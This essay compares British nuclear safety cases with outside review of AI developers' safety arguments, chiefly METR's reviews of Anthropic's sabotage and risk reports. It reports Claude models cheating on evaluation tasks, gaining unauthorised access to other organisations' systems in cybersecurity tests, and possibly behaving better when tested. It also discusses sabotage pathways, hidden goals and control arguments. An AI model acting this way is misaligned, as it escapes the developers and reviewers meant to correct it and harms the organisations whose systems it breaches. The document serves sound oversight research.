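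Sampling would have been less reliable after the MOD team had finished. By then the duct was rated "Tolerable", so its status no longer revealed the problem and an inspector would have had to examine the reasons for the rating. An inspector who chose samples by risk would probably have picked a fire hazard this serious. But if the same mistake concerned a hazard that looked routine, ONR would depend on the dutyholder's own reviewers to find it, and they might be no better than QinetiQ. For minor changes, which the licensee can make under its own arrangements, those reviewers may be the only ones.

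ONR's powers also don't stop people from believing that a plant must be safe because it has run for decades. In its 2022 guide, ONR gave inspectors the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe" and warned about safety cases that rely on an ageing plant's original design. Its powers don't ensure that a plant's staff understand the safety case either, as the neglected "low" alarm at THORP showed.

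## How outsiders have reviewed AI developers' safety arguments

In most of the public record of outsiders reviewing AI developers' safety arguments, the developer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed at least four of Anthropic's risk reports, in whole or in part.

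There is less evidence from other developers. Two outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, assessed the risks from four developers' internal use of AI, but it was METR's own assessment, not a review of arguments the developers had written.

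Anthropic deliberately avoided the term "safety case" for its first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), because the term might imply that the company had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. The report only described the risk as Anthropic saw it. A reviewer can therefore agree that the risk is "very low" without anyone having decided how low it needs to be.

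### The argument in the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic wrote the pilot report to practise making a safety argument and having it reviewed, because its own safety policy would require such an argument for future, more capable models. Anthropic (2025) considered the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would, without anyone intending it, take actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It called this sabotage risk and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

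The argument started from three claims about the model:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic supported the first claim with test results and everyday experience. For example, Opus 4 still occasionally got two-digit sums wrong, and earlier models had similar weaknesses. The second claim partly follows from the first. Carrying out a complicated plan in secret is a complex task, so a model that often fails at complex tasks would probably give itself away. For the third claim, Anthropic relied heavily on behavioural tests. Those tests are much weaker evidence if the model can hide its goals, so the third claim depends on the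 second.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine "pathways" to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data for future models, and interference with decisions in a major government. For each pathway, it estimated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, from its apparent goals, from Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to trouble, and from anything specific to that pathway.

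The three claims were most reassuring about pathways that require long, reliable and secret work, and less reassuring about harm from a single action. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking the company's secrets to damage it, but considered this pathway the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

The three claims are linked, which makes the argument more fragile than if they were independent, just as the links between the UK EPR's two computer platforms weakened its reliability figures. Anthropic did not put numbers on its claims, and its staff could not agree on a precise probability for the overall risk, but the company acknowledged that weakening any one of the argument's main supports could increase the risk substantially.

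### October 2025: METR agrees that the risk is low

METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October, nearly ten weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions only a "small team" and doesn't give the hours worked. The team saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the behaviour tests, and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. It could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

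Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its judgement to depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the relevant tests. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers considered essential for judging how capable the model might be. In effect, METR listed some reasons the argument might fail and asked Anthropic to rule them out.

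METR's questions led Anthropic to reconsider one of its answers. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people can monitor that text for signs of trouble. The text is less reliable evidence if training rewards the model for reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report.

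METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is weak support for so many assumptions. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates mattered because Anthropic used the similarity between models as evidence of safety.

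METR agreed with the overall conclusion but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Its main doubt, in this review and the next, was whether Anthropic's tests would reveal bad goals that a model did not show openly. Another significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how complex some kinds of sabotage would need to be. The first claim covers only complex actions, so a model that was bad at complex tasks might still do serious damage if a few simple changes to training data could cause it.

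An earlier draft of the review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The number fell largely because Anthropic revised the report in response. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern, but they reported that the exercise also led Anthropic to revise its view of the threats and change how it trained models.

### March 2026: the same conclusion, with more objections

The next review was faster. METR received Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and returned a draft review two weeks later. A small team again saw the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The report now had four main claims and eight pathways.

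METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It raised two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. METR had found misbehaviour that those tests missed, including 19 attempts in which the model cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its equipment and its method of detecting cheating between the two. None of the examples was severe, but they suggested that there might be other undiscovered problems.

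The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model was not too capable.

Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues concerned where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and METR had pointed out that other stages of training might also produce such goals. METR published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommended reading the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

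Anthropic's private answers settled three other issues, but the company added only one of those answers to the revised report, so people who read only the report can't see how Anthropic dealt with the other two. METR had to rely on Anthropic's account of some checks. For example, an automated scan of the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR that its staff had looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which largely satisfied METR.

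METR added that its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's argument did not include that evidence, which did not yet exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### May 2026: a conclusion the argument did not support

METR's third review covered one section of another Anthropic report on the same model. The section was about the danger that AI could automate scientific research, including research on AI itself, and so speed up dangerous developments. Anthropic's argument ran roughly as follows:

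1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and is not close to doing so.
2. It therefore cannot automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so Opus 4.6 cannot automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed where its limits were, so the first step relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support that step. The survey asked how likely it was that, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. The lowest answer available was "less than 50%", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given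 the same answers as 16 who each thought it was 1%.

The survey may also have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told them in the heading that it would use the results to help decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, and one table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave higher answers at first, and Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify what they meant.

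METR also disputed the later steps. It argued that an AI system could speed up AI research enormously without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought it probably would be, but did not investigate this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

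This review took just over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, when METR sent its text to Anthropic for checks before publication. A small team had a private document with the survey questions, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research speed. The team received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so it could not judge for itself how much pressure they had felt.

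Those summaries revealed a mistake. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. It then wrote an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and to make clear that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the tools. These corrections applied to Anthropic's description of the survey and did not make the survey a better test, so METR still found the argument inadequate.

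METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use, in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence, because some of the model's many users would probably have noticed if it could do this. But METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

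### The August 2026 report and its reviewers

Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models acting on goals or reasoning that their developers would reject, had grown to eight main claims with many subclaims, and the report also has a section on the argument's limitations. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the estimate to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents.

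The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could request an outside review but had not done so. Before publication, Anthropic instead had one of its own models, Mythos 5, spend 24 minutes checking the report's misalignment section against internal messages, documents and code. The model's review described the section as largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without fully addressing them. As the review acknowledged, a Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of an assessment of Claude models, but the review still gave the public some specific criticisms based on internal records.

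METR's reviews came two to three months later and differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive private data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

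### Reviewers inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it called "employee-like access". The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

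The published terms give METR more freedom than it had before. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language article, quotes Anthropic as promising not to veto METR's publications. Anthropic may still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what was removed.

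Anthropic's control over METR's earlier publications had varied:

| METR publication | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check the text before publication, mainly for confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| May 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
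| 5 November 2026, on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November redactions were made to the review with the deepest access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The nonprofit could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said the missing details could have helped other developers speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement where the evidence mattered most.

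OpenAI made similar arrangements the following month. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a great deal if the review concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

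Some critics doubt that these reviews amount to real oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Its May review is some evidence of independence, since METR published serious criticism even though Anthropic could have blocked it. But the need for Anthropic's permission also supports Gyges's point about authority.

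### Which flaws a reader could find

METR found several flaws that any careful reader with some technical knowledge could have found. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) as a sign that it would struggle with complex tasks. METR thought this was very weak evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Anyone who saw the survey questions could have spotted the weakness of the "less than 50%" option just as easily, but Anthropic had not published the questions.

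METR needed some background knowledge to find a missing premise in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic's 2025 report had stated that its argument assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. The assumption matters because another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give Claude more opportunities for sabotage. The Opus 4.6 report omitted it from the list of key assumptions, and someone who had not seen the earlier report would have seen nothing wrong. METR noticed the omission and still listed it as a significant issue after Anthropic's revisions.

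In October 2025, METR asked Anthropic to spell out which pieces of evidence were critical to the argument, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. This information is central to understanding a safety argument, but METR's expert reviewers could not get all of it from the text, despite having more than two months and an unredacted copy.

People who read the public reports are also limited in what they can judge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) went through the August report claim by claim. The report said that harm from widespread but undetected misalignment was "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, and thezvi objected that Anthropic was unlikely to have dealt with a problem it had not detected. Thezvi also objected that ruling out eight listed pathways does not rule out a ninth. Neither objection requires inside information, but thezvi found some of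 the other claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, including one about how Anthropic had trained the models.

Other flaws were not visible in the text, so METR depended on Anthropic to answer candidly. METR's March review stated that all five employees who first gave higher answers to the survey had later changed them. This repeated a mistake by Anthropic, which came to light only when Anthropic gave METR more detail about the follow-up conversations. Anthropic also told METR privately that the method behind one of its capability tests had problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably scored lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

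Sometimes the developer is also unaware of a problem. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its February report, and it retrospectively raised its risk rating from then from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed the report's sections on biological weapons. An expert reader might have asked whether any traffic bypassed the filters. But even a reviewer with access to the logs could have missed the problem, because the setting that disabled the filters had also disabled logging, according to The Next Web.

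A developer can find problems while preparing evidence for a reviewer. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

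Inside access also lets a reviewer compare what a company tells the public with what it believes. According to the public version of the August report, AI had "not yet" doubled Anthropic's research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with that estimate but did not show how close the figure was to two or how unsure Anthropic had been.

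## How far the nuclear precedent carries over to AI

The first proposals to use safety cases for frontier AI relied partly on precedent. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues noted that six British industries already used safety cases. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), cited their use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, but conceded that it was still unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

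Feakins and colleagues reduced this reasoning to a few lines. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, their techniques can help with frontier AI, and so AI developers should use safety cases too. They added a condition: if AI developers don't take over any of the techniques, the precedent gives them no support. Applied to nuclear power and to review by outsiders, the argument has four steps:

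1. Safety cases made nuclear risks reviewable by people who had not designed the plant.
2. They did so because nuclear plants and nuclear regulation have certain features.
3. Frontier AI has those features or could acquire them.
4. Safety cases should therefore make the risks of frontier AI reviewable too.

### What the nuclear record supports

The UK EPR is good evidence that safety cases can make nuclear risks reviewable. HSE's inspectors had not designed the reactor, but they found a serious weakness in its control systems and obtained changes before anyone built it in Britain. THORP gives reason for caution because its claim about detecting leaks stayed in the safety case for years while the gauge it relied on was in alarm. The record also doesn't show that safety cases work better than detailed rules.

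The missing comparison matters less for AI, because detailed rules are an alternative only if regulators know what to require. A regulator can set a maximum radiation dose, but nobody can yet name a test score that shows a model is safe. For now, a reviewer has to judge some form of safety argument, even if the developer doesn't call it a safety case.

It is harder to say which features made the nuclear method work, because nobody can rerun British nuclear history with one of them removed. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft provides a rough comparison. It had a safety case and an independent adviser, but no separate regulator could ground it, and few of the people who flew or maintained it knew that the safety case existed. A safety case seems to achieve little without the right institutions around it. But the Nimrod's oversight differed from nuclear regulation in several ways, so the comparison can't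 show which difference mattered most.

Seven features are plausible candidates:

| Feature | British nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Could AI acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to refuse | ONR can withhold permission | Several US bills, none of them law | Yes, through legislation |
| Hold points before the hazard exists | Before construction and before fuel arrives | Only those that companies set for themselves | Yes, though nobody can test a model before training |
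| A design that stays fixed during review | ONR assesses a stated version | Developers can freeze a model, but its tools, safeguards and uses change | Partly |
| Settled science and good practice | Decades of measurements and accepted designs | Little of either | Slowly, and perhaps not for every claim |
| Trained inspectors | Specialists who work for the regulator | Small teams, mostly at nonprofits | Yes, over several years |
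| Time | Months or years | Weeks | Partly, if reviewers can hold up a release |
| A reader inside the operator who uses the case daily | Operators, maintainers and engineers | Little public evidence of one | Yes, without any new law |

### A power to refuse

A nuclear licensee must make an adequate safety case before it can proceed, even if ONR's inspectors can't prove that the plant is dangerous. AI developers in the United States face no equivalent requirement.

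The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a plan based on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. But the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If an auditor found that a safety argument failed, the accord would give nobody the legal power to stop the release.

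Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describe two earlier proposals.

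| Proposal | Power it would create | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block releases that seem unacceptably dangerous, and issue emergency orders to halt | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |
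| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block unsafe models, and the law would override state AI laws | Reported in September |
| "Kill switch" bill | The Department of Homeland Security could order a model shut down in certain emergencies | House bill, announced in July |

The dates for the two newest proposals come from their sponsors. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's news release about the MONITOR Act. None of the proposals is law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) notes that a new Congress convenes in January. Any bill not passed by then will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

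The MONITOR Act is closest to nuclear practice because the developer would need permission. A power to block dangerous models could work very differently. Suppose a reviewer has spent six weeks on a safety argument and still can't say what would defeat one of its main claims. Under a licensing system, that is a good reason to withhold approval. But if the government must find the model dangerous before it can act, the reviewer's confusion may not be enough, and a developer could benefit from an argument nobody can follow.

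The SAFE AI Act would go further than ONR's powers in one respect, by letting the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would be mid-2028 even if the president signed it this month.

### Hold points before the hazard exists

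OpenAI already reviews a model before its staff use it and again before release, but the company itself decides whether the model passes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could create external hold points. Developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured case that each run was acceptably safe. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve both the run and the model's release.

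Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Belfield therefore uses computing power as a stand-in for danger. When Belfield wrote, the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold would concentrate regulation on the few companies that can afford such large training runs, but it would become less useful if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

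A safety case written before training could set out who would have access to the model, how the company would protect it from theft, at which hold points training would pause for tests, and what results would stop it. It could not show that the finished model would be safe. ONR accepts something similar in early reactor design, when much of the case consists of claims and intentions. The hold points would be useful only if a bad test result could stop the training run.

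### A frozen model in changing surroundings

An AI model is a file of numbers, so a developer can give reviewers an exact copy and keep it unchanged throughout the review, which is impossible with a reactor. But the risk also depends on the software around the model, the filters on its answers, and what people ask it to do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that changes in factors like these can make an auditor's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

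They recommend that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when one of them changes. For example, a reviewer might accept a safety argument about biological weapons only while every route to the model passes through a filter. If a team then opened an unfiltered route for contractors, the conclusion would no longer apply.

Nuclear plants change too, because licensees modify them for decades. At THORP, an unchecked modification eventually led to the leak. Reviewers need a reliable way to learn about changes that could undermine the safety argument. AI developers could build one, although they change their systems far more often than licensees change nuclear plants.

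### Thin science and few standards

Nuclear inspectors can compare a fuel calculation with laboratory measurements, or a proposed shutdown system with one they have already accepted. Reviewers of AI safety cases have much less to compare them with. Feakins and colleagues observe that other industries derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks. Researchers have not agreed which hazards a case should cover or what its top-level claim should be.

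AI developers also have no accepted level of risk to aim for. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nuclear energy set a precedent for risk thresholds, which people still use to judge safety-critical systems. Without an equivalent for AI, developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering while offering only a "veneer of safety". Anthropic was at least open about this when it declined to call its first risk report a safety case.

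Testing alone can't fill the gap. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without an act of sabotage, reviewers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. But a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still commit up to 1,000 acts of sabotage a day at that rate. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when people test it. A capable model, unlike a valve, might recognise a test and behave better during it. Better statistics won't solve that problem, so reviewers may be unable to check some claims until researchers find other evidence about a model's goals.

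Britain introduced nuclear safety cases in 1965, before nuclear science was complete, and its inspectors had no Safety Assessment Principles until 1979. AI reviewers could likewise build up good practice from the arguments they accept and reject, if enough of their reasoning is public for others to learn from.

### Who reviews, how quickly, and who uses the result

The accord's deadline will increase demand for auditors before many qualified people are available to hire. Brundage and colleagues call for accreditation, and for waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

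Time for reviewing AI safety arguments is just as scarce. ONR tells licensees to plan on three months for an ordinary permission, and HSE's formal issue about the UK EPR's control systems took 19 months to close. METR received Anthropic's report on Opus 4 in August 2025, so a 19-month review would end in March 2027. By August 2026, Anthropic was already using a much newer model, Mythos 5, to check its next risk report.

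A regulator with hold points could make a company wait, but Congress may not accept long delays. Reviewers can avoid starting from scratch each time. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with shorter reviews for new models and automated monitoring for daily changes. The shorter reviews would still have to cover anything that a new model's greater abilities had made unsafe.

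The safety case's use inside the company is easier to carry over to AI, because it doesn't require a law. A nuclear operator uses the safety case to learn which limits matter and why, and an AI developer's engineers could use one the same way. An engineer setting up a new platform could look up which safeguards the argument depends on and who must agree before anyone turns them off. Such a document might have prompted someone at Anthropic to notice that its biological weapons filters were not running on the contractors' platforms. For engineers to use the case this way, someone has to write it for them as well as for outside reviewers.

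### Hazard analysis and the whole life of a model

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Safety engineers usually begin by describing the system and its surroundings. They then identify hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and remove those they can. They reduce the risk from the rest, record the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it. The safety case explains and justifies these decisions throughout the system's life.

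Their example is a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction:

1. The model learned relevant facts from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove them all.
2. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers.
3. Some requests still get through, so the developer adds a method that trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
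4. Somebody with responsibility for the risk decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects. Training on people's ratings can, for instance, make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

According to Feakins and colleagues, much of the AI work instead starts with tests of a finished model. They contrast this with aviation, where a test flight without a crash would not be enough and engineers justify an aircraft's safety partly through their design decisions.

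The UK's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best replies. Hilton and colleagues suggest a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this would split up a process that reviewers should consider as a whole. But nuclear safety cases also come in stages, so the split does no harm if each stage carries forward the assumptions and unfinished work of the one before.

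The Institute has also helped to develop "control" arguments, which are arguments about whether a company's safeguards would hold if the model were trying to get around them. In one sketch, people play the part of a hostile model and try to defeat the safeguards. This is close to nuclear fault analysis, in which engineers assume that a pump has failed and check that the reactor still shuts down safely. AI researchers have therefore carried over at least one important technique, which partly meets the condition that Feakins and colleagues set. Their criticism still applies to cases that consist mostly of test results.

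ALARP is harder to carry over. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the risk appears infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer can stop adding precautions when further ones would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution is disproportionate, and the developer could never release anything. Somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum acceptable probability before ALARP can be applied. The nuclear regulator publishes benchmarks for this purpose.

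### What nuclear-level rigour would demand

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks AI companies invoke nuclear power without accepting the regulatory scrutiny it involves. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for licences for the most capable models while complaining that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate. Nuclear regulators examine everything from the uranium and the software to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a disaster. As an example from outside the nuclear industry, Khlaaf cites the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, to which a minor software bug contributed.

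Taking the nuclear comparison seriously would mean regulating AI systems' data, hardware and software now, and dealing with present harms such as discrimination as well as possible catastrophes. Khlaaf argued that the methods for this already existed, but opposed a general licensing scheme because AI systems use ordinary software components, and a broad licence could restrict computing as a whole and favour a few large companies.

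Belfield's threshold partly addresses the worry about licensing, since it would apply only to very large training runs. Regulating components is harder. Inspectors can check the software that filters a model's answers much as they would other software, but they can't inspect the part of a neural network that makes it honest, because nobody knows how to isolate such a part. Feakins and colleagues, who want the AI field to learn more from safety engineering, also expect it will be hard to prove mathematically that networks this complex behave correctly.

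Khlaaf's point about small failures has held up better than the claim in the same article that the larger dangers were only hypothetical. Anthropic has since found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A safety case that covered only the model's abilities and goals would have missed the ordinary software setting that disabled the filters on the contractors' platforms.

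### How writing a safety case affects its authors

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who set out to show that a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. This is close to Leveson's objection, but Greenblatt adds that AI companies very probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case, so they would be under pressure to produce a bad one.

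Greenblatt would rather have AI developers publish risk reports that collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Independent outsiders would review each report and say whether the company's redactions hid anything important. Ideally, outsiders would also write the report, with the same access as employees. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has since moved partly in this direction.

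Greenblatt also considers the best argument for safety cases, which is that they put the burden of proof on developers. When evidence is scarce, a finding that "the company can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. The same evidence could be reported as "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would alarm people enough to make anyone act.

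The replies are mixed:

- Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case already requires developers to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to safety cases done badly.
- An Anthropic researcher says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that arguing about a real model changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". The team had to find out which security measures and evidence it actually had, which its earlier exercises with imaginary models had not required.
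- A reader who commented on Greenblatt's post pointed out that the situation would be very different if someone evaluated the safety cases and could restrict a company's work when safety was in doubt.

The last reply seems the most important, because Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on companies being free to go ahead anyway. If a regulator could refuse permission, a failed safety case would have consequences. But authors would also have a stronger reason to persuade the regulator, so the bias that worries Leveson would remain.

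Renaming the document doesn't remove that bias either. Anthropic's reports are closer to Greenblatt's proposal than to a nuclear safety case, yet one of them relied on a badly designed staff survey. METR caught this because it was looking for weaknesses, and a reviewer can do that whatever the document is called.

### What researchers have used the nuclear analogy for

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often have weapons in mind. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the non-proliferation framework raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical regulation of particular sectors. This criticism concerns treaties and inspections meant to stop technology from spreading, and has little bearing on whether an AI company should have to explain why its model is safe.

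*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveyed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fell into four groups: early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. Hatz found the last group relatively new and "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks. That group's recommendations included risk limits set in advance, a single oversight body with deep technical expertise, and rules that define reportable incidents before any happen.

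This optimism is weak evidence that the nuclear approach will work. Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, which may have left out some sceptics. The lessons these works draw also can't be tested, because nuclear history happened only once. Hatz's main finding was that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. It gives researchers precise concepts, helps them anticipate what may fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

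### The parts that survive

Several nuclear review methods would work for AI without new laws. A reviewer can list what an adequate argument should cover before reading the developer's version, follow one important claim down to the raw data, and trace each assumption to where it first appeared. METR's assurance checklist was already a step in this direction. Developers can also make sure their own staff understand the argument, including any parts a contractor wrote.

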